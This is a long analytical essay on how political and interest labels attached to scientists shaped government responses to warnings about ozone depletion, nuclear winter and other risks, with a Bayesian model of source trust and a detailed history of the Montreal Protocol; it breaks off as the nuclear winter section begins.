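# How the perceived politics of those who warned shaped responses to technical risk warnings, from ozone to AI

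## How a warning gets a political label, and how to tell whether the label mattered

Scientists and engineers sometimes foresee a danger before others can, and then have to persuade governments to act on a forecast. People who cannot check the forecast have to judge the forecasters, and may consider their politics. Five warnings from the past half-century show how much the effects of such judgments can differ.

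From 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the high-altitude ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In the early 1980s atmospheric scientists warned of nuclear winter, in which smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Climate scientists have warned governments since the 1970s that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is heating the planet. Public health officials and virologists warned of pandemics for decades before COVID-19. The most recent warnings, from researchers and later from the heads of AI companies, are that advanced AI could escape human control or help people do enormous damage.

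A risk's warning community is the scientists, engineers, officials and advocates who publicly raise it. A warning has a political label (scholars also call this partisan coding) when the public believes that the warning or the people giving it belong to one party or ideological side. An interest label is the belief that the people giving a warning do so for their own gain, such as research funding, market power or favourable rules. Company leaders who ask for their own industry to be regulated often attract an interest label, because listeners suspect regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. Uptake is what governments did after a warning (research money, voluntary agreements, binding rules or treaties) and how long each took.

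Critics often attach both labels at once, for instance by saying that scientists want bigger government because government pays for their laboratories. But the two labels affect trust differently. A political label splits an audience. *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists* (Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte, 2024) found that conservatives trusted researchers at a "liberal" institute less than liberals did, and that the pattern reversed for a "conservative" one. An interest label can lower trust on every side, because people of any party can suspect a financial motive. A prominent conservative who endorses a warning from the left therefore weakens its political label, but does little to weaken the interest label if she owns shares in a firm that stands to profit.

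### Four kinds of politics

The messengers' actual politics are the easiest thing to measure, and American scientists lean left. In a 2009 Pew Research Center survey, 55% of scientists called themselves Democrats and 6% Republicans. Including independents who leaned toward either party, the figures were 81% and 12%.

In the same year, however, 64% of the public thought of scientists as neither liberal nor conservative, while 20% thought them liberal and 9% conservative. Among scientists, 56% saw their own profession as liberal. When the Pew Research Center asked the public again in 2014, the answers had barely changed, with 64% choosing "neither" and 24% "liberal". So a profession can be heavily one-sided without most people noticing, and it gets a political label only when somebody points out its politics or ties them to a particular dispute.

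A warning that seems to call for new taxes will worry people who dislike taxes, whoever delivers it. Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, named the tendency to doubt that a problem exists because of dislike for the proposed remedy. In one of their experiments, described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 55% of Republicans accepted a warming forecast when the proposed answer was free-market technology, against 22% when it was government regulation. Liberals showed a similar pattern on home break-ins when the proposed answer was looser gun laws. Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, make a similar argument from history, tracing conservative distrust of science to hostility towards market regulation. If they are right, much of the apparent reaction to scientists is a reaction to what governments would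 have to do about their findings.

A warning can also get a political label from the positions party leaders take. Supporters learn from these signals, called party cues, which position is theirs, and opponents can learn which position to avoid. Merkley and Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, argue that Republican voters grew sceptical of climate science largely in reaction to cues from Democratic politicians. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives' doubts about warming followed what political elites were saying, but doubts about evolution did not.

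*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), a study of AI laws in American state legislatures, lists four triggers that can turn a new issue partisan, and any of them can give a warning its political label. The first is the definition of the problem. Treating AI as a new kind of problem may avoid old quarrels that treating it as a problem of racial bias would revive. The second is the policy tool, since a broad regulator raises questions about the size of government that a narrow safety rule may not. The third is who joins the debate. Academics tend to keep both parties listening, while civil rights groups or technology executives may set off an opposing coalition. The fourth is the policy area in which the issue lands. An AI bill filed under criminal justice inherits the existing fight over criminal justice, and Jacobson and colleagues call the search for a less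 contested area "subsystem shopping". Only one of the four triggers concerns who is speaking, so a partisan warning may have become partisan for reasons other than its messengers.

### Why a listener may discount a partisan source

It is tempting to treat anyone who dismisses a scientist for being on the other side as simply irrational. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why that is too quick. Let p be the listener's belief in the danger before hearing the warning, h the chance that this source would warn if the danger were real, and f the chance that it would warn if the danger were not. Then:

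P(danger given warning) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the probability that the danger is real and the source warns of it. The denominator adds the probability of a false alarm. If a listener starts out thinking the danger unlikely (p = 0.1) and trusts the source to warn of a real danger nine times in ten (h = 0.9), the listener's updated estimate depends only on f.

| How the listener sees the source | f | Belief after the warning |
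|---|---|---|
| Careful, with few false alarms | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Would probably warn regardless | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| Unexpected messenger, who hardly ever warns without cause | 0.02 | 0.83 |

In the top row the calculation is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or one half. Three people could start from the same belief, hear the same words, reason correctly and still end up at 0.50, 0.14 and 0.83. Their answers differ because the ratio of h to f is 9 in the top row, 1.5 in the middle and 45 at the bottom. When h and f are equal, the warning carries no information, because the source was equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real.

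*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) separates two traits that feed into f. Skill is a scientist's ability to detect the truth, and bias is the tendency to express a position regardless of the evidence. Scientists can raise false alarms because they lack skill or because they are biased. A political label mainly affects perceived bias, so it can reduce trust in a scientist even when nobody questions their competence.

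A political label can also undercut agreement among scientists, which is usually their best argument. If ten experts reach the same conclusion independently, each warning further multiplies the odds that the risk is real. If the listener thinks all ten share a political motive, their warnings together are little more evidence than one. As Orchinik and colleagues point out, near-unanimity in a field could come from high skill or from collusion, and people have to decide which explains it.

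The bottom row of the table describes an unexpected messenger, someone whose known politics or interests would lead listeners not to expect the warning. The political scientist Randall Calvert built a model of this effect in 1985. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied his reasoning to foreign policy, arguing that when an adviser known to favour a course of action advises against it, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have conveyed. The figure of 0.83 is a little too high, though, because a person disinclined to warn will probably stay silent about some real dangers too, which lowers h as well as f. With h at 0.3 instead of 0.9, the listener's belief rises only to about 0.63, which is still higher than it would be after a warning from the careful source.

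This simple version cannot produce backlash, because a warning always raises belief, if only slightly, so long as h is larger than f. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that two people can reasonably move in opposite directions once a further factor affects how they read the evidence. In one example, Alice thinks the death penalty deters crime (probability 0.8) but suspects that most experts disagree and that experts who are wrong produce unreliable studies. Bob's beliefs are the mirror image. Each then reads two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Alice attributes the study that contradicts her view to researcher bias and takes the other more seriously. Under the numbers Jern and colleagues assign, her belief rises to about 0.88, while Bob's falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues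 do not claim that people in real experiments reasoned like this, only that the experiments they re-examined could not rule it out.

### What the model leaves out

The formula takes f as given. A listener can apply Bayes' rule correctly even if the figure of 0.6 came from an opponent of the warning who made it up. The discount can therefore be rational whether or not the scientists deserved it.

It also leaves out what people want to be true. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated wishful thinking from Bayesian reasoning by giving people messages that the answer to a factual question was above or below their own median guess, the point they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A Bayesian would learn nothing from such a message about whether its source was truthful. Thaler's subjects still judged the sources in ways that fitted their politics, on climate change and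 six other topics. Group loyalty and solution aversion can both work this way. Neither requires the listener to have a view about how often scientists raise false alarms, so improving the scientists' reputation would not necessarily help.

Differences in trust can explain why one warning failed to persuade half its audience, but under standard Bayesian assumptions they cannot make it rational for two parties to drift apart in a predictable direction. As Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization*, those assumptions require a person's present opinion to match their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Someone who can already foresee that another decade of warnings will make them more sceptical ought to be more sceptical today. Dorst thinks such drift can be rational, but gives up the standard assumptions to allow for it.

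### Testing whether a label mattered

A warning may get a political label and then fail for some other reason. To show that the label made a difference, a historian needs to know who attached it and when, whether responses to the warning changed afterwards, and whether something else explains the outcome just as well.

Judging whether a label mattered depends largely on dates. A label that appears after a government has already refused to act cannot have caused the refusal, though it may have supplied an excuse. The source of the label also matters. It can come from opponents, party leaders or the warners themselves, and only in the last case could the warners have avoided it by behaving differently. Merkley and Stecula had unusually good evidence for the order of events because they used nearly 200 opinion polls covering 1986 to 2014. Cues from Democratic politicians came before the rise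 in Republican scepticism, and according to Big Think, changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues. There is less evidence of this kind for government decisions, and the order has to be established from dated speeches, votes and memoranda.

Uptake also differs from public opinion. Voters may divide sharply over a warning while officials keep negotiating a treaty, and a bill may fail in committee because of a label that most voters have never heard of. A label can also speed up action if the party associated with the warning holds power, though there is a risk that the party's successors will undo the work.

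Besides the political label, the main possible explanations for how people responded to a warning are the cost of acting, the availability of substitutes, the position of the affected industry and sincere scientific doubt. Firms that can sell a replacement have less reason to fight, so a warning might then succeed under almost any label. Cost is the hardest of these to separate from the label. An expensive remedy gives industry a reason to resist and gives the party closer to industry a reason to call the warning partisan. Cost then produces both the label and the delay, so the two appear together even if the label had no effect.

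Changes in who supports each party can also mislead. The Pew Research Center found in October 2025 that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. In a 2026 study summarised by Harvard Kennedy School, Jonathan Schulman and colleagues attribute the growth of this gap over fifty years largely to groups with lower trust, such as rural and religious Americans, moving into the Republican Party. Such a gap can widen without anyone changing their mind about scientists. But this explanation fits slow change better than sudden change, such as the 22-percentage-point fall in Republican confidence between April 2020 and December 2021, because a party's membership does not turn over that quickly.

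Even careful use of the test leaves only five cases and at least as many possible causes. The warnings differed in cost, in the number of firms involved, in how soon the harm would arrive and in how certain the science was, so no two of them differ only in their label. They are not independent either, because later warners and their opponents could learn from earlier fights. American politics also grew more polarised over the same decades, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a label from the effect of the period. The comparison also covers only famous warnings, and omits those that drew no public quarrel because governments dealt with them quietly or ignored them. Jacobson and colleagues faced a similar limit because they studied only AI laws that had passed, which can show how those bills survived but not why others failed.

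Most of the evidence is also American, and comes from a system in which two parties take opposing sides on nearly every issue. The same warning from the same scientists might never get a political label in a country with several parties, or in one where a conservative government takes up an environmental cause.

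## Ozone depletion, 1974–2022: a warning taken up by conservative governments

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use in the 1930s as refrigerants that neither poisoned people nor caught fire. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foam, solvents and air conditioners. CFCs react with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere and rain does not wash them out, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (O₃), then loses it to a stray oxygen atom and can start again:

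Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Because the second reaction returns the chlorine unchanged, one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and can harm crops and plankton.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan worked out in 1973, while studying rocket exhaust, how chlorine destroys ozone in a chain reaction, but they thought very little chlorine reached the stratosphere. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as a large source. None of these scientists had set out to condemn CFCs, as Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator on ozone, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Rowland (1987) recalled proposing his project with Molina to the US Atomic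 Energy Commission, which had paid for his radiochemistry since 1956.

### Attacks on the chemists, and the aerosol ban

The industry's defenders called Molina and Rowland scaremongers. In 1975 DuPont, a leading CFC manufacturer, ran a full-page advertisement asking for more facts "before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, a tribute to Rowland by the environmental campaign group EIA. That July a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by campaigners. The atmospheric scientist Harold Schiff, quoted in Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012), recalled that the industry disputed every step of the argument: that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they broke apart there, and that the chlorine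 then destroyed ozone. Measurements could settle all three points, and in 1975 and 1976 they went against the industry. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences concluded that CFCs were a serious threat.

According to the New York Times obituary of Rowland, as quoted by the environmental group EDF, an article in the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* accused the two chemists of being KGB agents out to destroy capitalism. The EIA says the article only implied this. This early attempt to label them politically had no visible effect on policy. The magazine had an obvious stake in spray cans, and other researchers were testing the theory by methods that did not depend on Rowland's loyalties.

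In August 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. The agency could therefore act without proof of harm. In 1978, four years after Molina and Rowland's paper, it banned CFCs as propellants in nonessential aerosols. The affected products were worth $3 billion, according to Militello (2019) in *The Battle of Montreal*, but manufacturers soon found other propellants. The ban did not cover refrigeration and electronics, where CFCs were harder to replace.

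### The stall under Reagan, and the change at the EPA

In 1977 Ronald Reagan wrote that "virtually every one of us is an environmentalist at heart", a line quoted in *Seeds of Dissensus* (2026). After becoming president in 1981, he put Anne Gorsuch in charge of the EPA. She cut its budget by a quarter and its staff by a fifth, according to Bunk's *How Reagan's EPA Chief Paved the Way for Trump's Assault*. Work on ozone stalled. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group formed in 1980, lobbied against further rules, and DuPont suspended its research on substitutes.

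Ideology was probably only part of the reason. The American aerosol ban had stopped world CFC emissions from rising for a few years, so the problem seemed to be going away. Governments with different politics lost interest too. Militello recounts that the European Community ignored requests from the United Nations Environment Programme in 1980 and 1981 to set limits on CFCs.

Gorsuch resigned in March 1983 during a scandal over the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and William Ruckelshaus took over. Mid-level EPA officials saw an opening and argued that the United States had already restricted its own aerosols and should support other countries that wanted to do the same. Late that year the United States joined the Toronto Group, in which Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland were pressing for international controls. A change of agency head had been enough to reverse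 the policy under the same president.

In March 1985, 43 countries met in Vienna to complete a convention on protecting the ozone layer. It provided for research and information exchange but named no chemicals to control. Even so, Allen Wallis, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, advised Secretary of State George Shultz to withhold the American signature, because he saw the convention as a first step towards international regulation. Pressure from private companies helped overcome his objection, according to Militello. The American delegation also won a resolution to restart talks on binding controls, with 1987 as the target.

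Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had not revealed the drop because their computers rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

Accounts differ on how much this "ozone hole" contributed to the treaty. New Statesman (2012) gives it almost all the credit, arguing that politicians acted after a public outcry and that scientists' careful arguments had not been enough. In an oral history published by ADST, an association that records diplomats' recollections, Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who negotiated much of the treaty, also remembered it as one of the big events affecting the talks. Benedick and Militello play down its role. In 1987 most scientists still treated the hole as an anomaly, since the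 models had not predicted it and it might have had a natural cause. It probably drew public attention while the negotiators kept basing their arguments on the models. The hole did not persuade Britain, which continued to resist controls even though its own scientists had discovered it.

### Industry changes its position

In September 1986, three months before formal negotiations began, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international limits. DuPont explained its own change of position the same month in its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues*. The company still saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but acknowledged that all the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions grew to between three and five times those levels. DuPont made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs,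 according to the Environmental Research Foundation's *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #3* (1986), so opponents of a treaty had lost their most important ally.

The science had become more persuasive, but American companies also had a legal reason to reconsider. The environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had sued the EPA, and a court had given the agency until 1 December 1987 to publish a proposed decision on further domestic rules. In papers circulated with the Council on Environmental Quality's *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (1987), officials explained that the Clean Air Act set a low threshold for action, but that American rules alone would not save the ozone layer and would put American firms at a disadvantage. A treaty would impose similar costs on their foreign competitors.

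The NRDC had little standing among conservatives, but its lawsuit gave even committed deregulators a reason to want an ozone treaty, because the likely alternative was domestic regulation. The group could therefore influence Republicans through the courts without having to persuade them that it was right about ozone.

### The fight inside the administration

In November 1986 the State Department, with the agreement of several other agencies, adopted an ambitious negotiating position that called for a freeze on CFCs, then cuts that might eventually reach 95%. Early in 1987 officials at the Interior and Commerce departments and the White House science office, along with some White House staff, tried to reopen the question in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet-level body chaired by Attorney General Edwin Meese. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987)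 included objections to acting without enough other countries. Paul Gigot, a Wall Street Journal editorial writer then serving on the council's staff, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down. He also warned, in a memo published by the National Security Archive (2024), that the administration might find itself "allied with Germany's Green Party!" Gigot was trying to make the policy suspect by pointing out who else supported it.

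Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the resistance. Some of his arguments were substantial. He doubted that enough countries would join, worried about the cost and safety of substitutes, and wanted to wait for scientists to agree. His department also thought that Europe and Japan should match the American aerosol ban before anyone scheduled new cuts. Assistant Secretary of State Negroponte replied in *Ozone Negotiations Letter to Attorney General Meese* (1987) that the United States had proposed this four years earlier. Other countries had refused because Americans still used more CFCs per person than Europeans did, even after the ban.

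Hodel made his most famous suggestion at a council meeting in May, when he proposed a public campaign for hats, sunglasses and sun cream as one possible alternative to curbing CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that environmentalists named it the "Ray-Ban Plan" and that several groups demanded his resignation. David Doniger of the NRDC pointed out that animals and crops would not be wearing sunglasses. Hodel's spokesman said that he was not particularly attached to the idea and simply wanted the president to have several options. An aide asked why Reagan should be "boxed into an option" that conflicted with the administration's philosophy. This comes close to solution aversion, since the aide objected to the remedy and said nothing about whether the danger was real.

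TIME's *Don Hodel's Ray-Ban Plan* reports that Hodel soon retreated after attacks from environmentalists and other administration officials. Benedick believed the backlash eventually led Reagan himself to decide in favour of strong controls. Benedick had a personal reason to remember Hodel's side as ridiculous, because some of its members had tried to have him dismissed as chief negotiator. But the ridicule did make it embarrassing for other conservatives to join Hodel's side.

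Shultz wrote to Meese in early June, asking to take the dispute to the president without more delay. Meese answered that every cabinet member with an interest should be heard first.

### The economists' calculation

Economists who disliked regulation gave the treaty some of its strongest support. On 15 May Thomas Moore, a member of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, had asked for the cabinet papers to include a short passage on costs and benefits. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) used the EPA's risk assessment to estimate how many skin cancer deaths the treaty would prevent among Americans alive in 1987 or born by 2075.

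| Step | Deaths avoided | Economic benefit (1987 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze plus a 20% cut | 992,900 | about $1.3 trillion |
| A further 30% cut | 78,700 | $106 billion |

In both rows, the benefit is roughly $1.3 million for each death avoided, after discounting. Moore estimated that the freeze and first cut would cost at most $13 billion, so the benefits were about 100 times the cost. The second cut had a lower ratio but still looked worthwhile. He left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and crop damage, which would have strengthened the case. The forecast of deaths was very uncertain, but even if the EPA had overstated it tenfold, the benefits of the freeze and first cut would still have been about ten times the cost.

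Moore did assume that people would not change their behaviour, and Hodel wanted to challenge that assumption. Talking points filed with the Council on Environmental Quality memo contain the answer that people enjoy going outside without covering up and would pay a good deal to keep doing so. Avoiding the sun or wearing hats and sunglasses therefore has a cost, even if it might reduce the number of cancers.

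For the cabinet council's meeting with Reagan on 18 June, the economists prepared notes explaining how they had come to support controls. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), they complained that environmentalists had too often been like "the boy who cried 'wolf'" and recalled their own opposition to unnecessary regulation. They wrote that they had changed their minds only after examining the best data available. They used their position as unexpected messengers, agreeing with their audience that environmentalists raised too many false alarms before explaining why this warning deserved attention.

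### Reagan's decision and the treaty

Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June that he did not yet have the answers. An options paper from the Domestic Policy Council set out the questions for him to decide. The State Department and the EPA disagreed with the Interior Department on several of them.

| Question | State and EPA | Interior |
|---|---|---|
| Should the United States seek credit for its 1978 aerosol ban? | No | Yes |
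| How should the first cut, of 20%, take effect? | Automatically, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to reverse it | Only if a majority votes for it after a scientific review in 1990 |
| Should the treaty schedule a second cut, of 30%? | Yes, automatically, unless two-thirds vote to reverse it | No |

Reagan initialed the option chosen by the State Department and EPA every time. No other agency supported them on the automatic second cut. Six agencies, including Defense and Justice, wanted the second cut to depend on a new vote, while Interior, Commerce and the science office opposed scheduling it. The White House (1987) issued his formal instructions on 25 June.

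Nobody has established exactly what led to the decision, and the National Security Archive describes the days between the meeting and the decision as something of a mystery. Benedick gave most of the credit to Shultz, who had great influence with Reagan. The archive's researchers think the cost-benefit analysis must have played a major role, and note that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened conservatives in the administration that summer. Shultz later suggested a more personal motive. *Reagan Administration Officials at First Dismissed the Ozone Hole. Here's What Changed* (Waxman, 2019) reports that Reagan had a cancerous growth removed from his nose in 1985 and loved riding outdoors. Lee Thomas, who had succeeded Ruckelshaus at the EPA, remembered the president as especially supportive once it was clear that business backed the treaty and that substitutes would have a market.

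The administration deliberately did not publicise the decision, possibly to spare Hodel's side further embarrassment or to avoid drawing attention to a president who had campaigned against regulation and was now supporting a large new set of rules. Republican voters therefore received no prominent cue from Reagan that summer, but they also did not see their leaders argue about the treaty for months.

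On 16 September 1987, thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and scheduled cuts to half that level. The US Senate, which had a Democratic majority, unanimously approved the treaty in March 1988.

The scientists and negotiators had also tried not to give opponents an easy target. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the evidence, even where it was ambiguous, and recalled that environmental groups in the 1980s generally avoided predicting an apocalypse. About 150 scientists from several countries had produced a joint assessment of the atmosphere, which made it hard to treat the science as one government's project. This approach may well have helped, although Benedick was describing his own successful strategy. Other accounts, including Militello's, rely heavily on his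 book about the negotiations, so they add less independent support than their number suggests.

### Britain's opposite course

Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government had access to the same science but opposed strong controls for most of the 1980s. The European Community was the main opponent of such controls, and its position closely followed that of its large producers, including Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France. Company executives sat on official delegations. According to Benedick, the Americans once found a Community negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. In March 1987 the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that Community ministers had agreed on a common approach to the protocol (Hansard, 1987), so Britain was defending its producers as part of a bloc.

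Benedick made the more serious accusation that in 1985 the British government had stopped funding the Antarctic team that discovered the ozone hole, "for obvious political motives", and that an American chemical industry association had paid instead. He was in a position to know about the funding but could only infer the motive, and he was not a neutral observer of Europe. Reinstein thought Benedick had taken the dispute personally, and that it was closer to a trade negotiation. ICI did not yet have substitutes, while DuPont and other companies were already working on them. About 40% of Europe's CFC production was exported, so the Europeans wanted to limit production alone. As the limits tightened, they could then have cut exports first and kept their own customers supplied while importing countries ran short.

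Thatcher, a trained chemist, changed course in 1988. In March 1989 her government hosted an international conference in London on saving the ozone layer. European countries and the United States agreed that month to faster cuts, but developing countries objected to the cost of substitutes, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.

By the time Thatcher took up ozone protection, the science was firmer than it had been at Montreal, and British industry had much less to gain from delay. In March 1988 an international panel organised by American agencies had reported measured ozone losses over the populated northern hemisphere and confirmed that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The Montreal treaty had also limited the business that ICI was trying to protect. DuPont was now calling for a complete phase-out, and in September 1988 Thomas did the same, according to the Los Angeles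 Times' *The Nation* (1988). Thatcher's scientific training may have made her quicker to accept the new evidence, and she spoke about climate change in the same period. In 1990 governments meeting in London replaced the treaty's 50% cut with a full phase-out.

### Did conservative leaders make the difference?

Conservatives governed both Britain and the United States, but the two governments did not move together, so conservative leadership alone does not explain their positions. The countries differed more in the interests of their chemical companies, and each government's position matched those interests fairly well.

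American firms wanted equal rules abroad. Militello takes this explanation furthest, reading the protocol as an attempt to impose on the world a level of protection that Americans already had. In his account, "regulatory nationalism", a tradition going back to the New Deal, defeated a newer conservative nationalism whose supporters saw treaties as a threat to American sovereignty. His reading explains why the State Department and chemical companies could want the same treaty. It explains less well who won, because Hodel also claimed to be defending American interests when he asked for credit for the aerosol ban and equal sacrifices from other countries. Both sides appealed to the national interest, and the president still had to choose between their versions of it.

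The availability of substitutes is another popular explanation. In 2015 Shultz urged Republicans to treat climate policy as an "insurance policy", as he said Reagan had treated ozone. The Wall Street Journal's editors replied that the comparison failed because DuPont could replace CFCs at a decent price in the 1980s and nothing similar existed for fossil fuels. Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* (2015) recounts the exchange. The dates fit the editors' argument only partly. In 1988, after the treaty, DuPont officials still thought that alternatives for refrigeration and other key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. In 1987 companies had promising research and could expect to sell the results, but they needed the treaty to give customers a reason to pay more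 for a new chemical while the old one was still cheap.

The small number of producers also helped. Industrialised countries made nearly all the world's CFCs and used about 90% of them, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the problem. Voters could also easily understand the harm. By one widely accepted estimate, each 1% loss of ozone would cause 20,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. Skin cancer was not obviously a partisan issue, and reducing it accounted for all of the benefits in Moore's table.

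These conditions would probably have produced some kind of treaty without Reagan's support for the strongest options. Nearly every agency accepted a freeze, and most accepted an automatic 20% cut. Reagan's distinctive choice was the automatic second cut. Moore's figures, in which the freeze and first cut accounted for 93% of the deaths avoided, understate the importance of that choice. The State Department and the EPA argued that companies could achieve a 20% cut with recycling and conservation, and that only the larger reduction would make them develop substitutes. If they were right, Reagan's choice helped create the industry that made a full phase-out affordable.

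Reagan's reputation as a conservative may have mattered just as much. A Democratic Senate would probably have approved a strong treaty from a president of either party, since it had already passed a resolution urging an automatic 50% cut. Republican votes were less certain, and Reagan's signature made it difficult to describe the treaty as a left-wing project. There is no similar treaty from a Democratic president to compare it with, so the size of this effect is a guess.

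### Later attempts to make ozone partisan

A more determined effort to label the science came after Republicans won control of the House of Representatives in 1994. In September 1995 Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, chaired a subcommittee hearing on whether scientists and officials had exaggerated the danger. Representatives Tom DeLay and John Doolittle sponsored bills to repeal or delay the American phase-out. The physicist Fred Singer was among the sceptical witnesses. He and other critics of climate science had started out by denying that CFCs damaged ozone, according to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists.

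The bills did not become law. The label came eight years after the treaty and months before the ban on producing and importing CFCs took effect. Companies had already spent heavily on substitutes, and a repeal would have rewarded those that had not. Leaving the protocol would also have exposed American exporters to its restrictions on trade with non-members. Republicans would have had to disown Reagan's treaty and the phase-out date that George H. W. Bush had brought forward. Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen the following month, which did not help the repeal effort either.

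Resentment of the ozone rules persisted in jokes. In 2016 Donald Trump told a crowd in West Virginia that hairspray "used to be real good" before the rules, The Intercept (2016) reported. But in December 2020 he signed a law cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016 to phase them down.

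By the time the Kigali Amendment reached the Senate, American manufacturers already faced limits at home and supported similar limits abroad, much as they had in 1987. The Senate approved it in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republicans voted in favour, and all 27 votes against came from Republicans.

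## Nuclear winter, 1982–2025: a warning tied to opposition to the arms build-up

The theory of nuclear winter grew out of research on the ozone layer. Nuclear fireballs turn some of the nitrogen in the air into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. For a 1982 special issue on nuclear war, the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to work out what such a war would do to the atmosphere. He and John Birks of the University of Colorado modelled the effects and found no significant loss of ozone, because the superpowers had been replacing their largest bombs with greater numbers of smaller ones, which lift less nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere. According to Martin's *Nuclear winter* (1988), they then happened to think about smoke. Quick calculations suggested that smoke from the fires after a nuclear war could absorb enough sunlight to produce "twilight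 at noon".

Crutzen and Birks did not calculate how cold it would get. Soot absorbs visible sunlight but lets much of the infrared heat from the ground escape to space, so the surface cools while the smoky air above it warms. The warmed smoke can then rise into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years because there is almost no rain to wash it out.

### The TTAPS study

Richard Turco, who studied the effects of nuclear weapons at a Los Angeles research company, read the *Ambio* paper and realised that the loss of sunlight could cause a severe drop in temperature. He worked out the consequences with Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack of NASA's Ames Research Center and the Cornell astronomer Carl Sagan. Their study became known as TTAPS, after their initials. Sagan, Toon and Pollack had already studied how dust cools a planet. In 1971 the Mariner 9 spacecraft had reached Mars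 during a global dust storm and measured surface temperatures much lower than usual.

Reason's *Nuclear Winter*, a critical article that the libertarian magazine published in 1985, explains how the group estimated the smoke. They multiplied four quantities:

smoke = area set alight × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel burned × share of burned fuel that becomes smoke

Nobody knew any of the four precisely. If each figure were twice too high, the total would be 16 times too high.

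The amount of smoke matters so much because sunlight fades roughly exponentially as it passes through. Leaving aside scattered light, the fraction reaching the ground is e^(−τ), where τ (the optical depth) is proportional to the amount of smoke overhead. About 3% of the sunlight gets through at a τ of 3.5, and about 70% with a tenth as much smoke. A dispute over how much cities would burn could therefore become one over whether there would be a nuclear winter at all.

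The group ran several dozen imaginary wars through their model. Two of them received most of the attention.

| | Baseline war | Attack on cities only |
|---|---|---|
| Total explosive yield | 5,000 megatons | 100 megatons |
| Number of explosions | 10,400 | 1,000 |
| Explosions over cities | About 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Time below freezing | About three months | About two months |

In the baseline war, sunlight at the ground fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures in the northern hemisphere dropped to between −20°C and −25°C, depending on the account. Many people were surprised that the much smaller war gave a similar result. The smaller war had a fiftieth of the explosive yield but half as many explosions over cities, and the group also assumed about twice as much combustible material. Martin objected that readers easily took this scenario to mean that any 100-megaton war would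 cause nuclear winter. A war of that size against realistic military targets would burn relatively few cities and, according to the models of 1988, probably cause little cooling.

The model was also one-dimensional: it calculated how light and heat moved up and down, but not how winds carried heat sideways. It spread the smoke evenly over the hemisphere from the start and treated land and sea separately. The group acknowledged that heat from the oceans would make the cooling about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller along coasts. According to Martin, most readers missed this qualification because the abstract and tables highlighted the extreme results for land.

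### A publicity campaign before the paper

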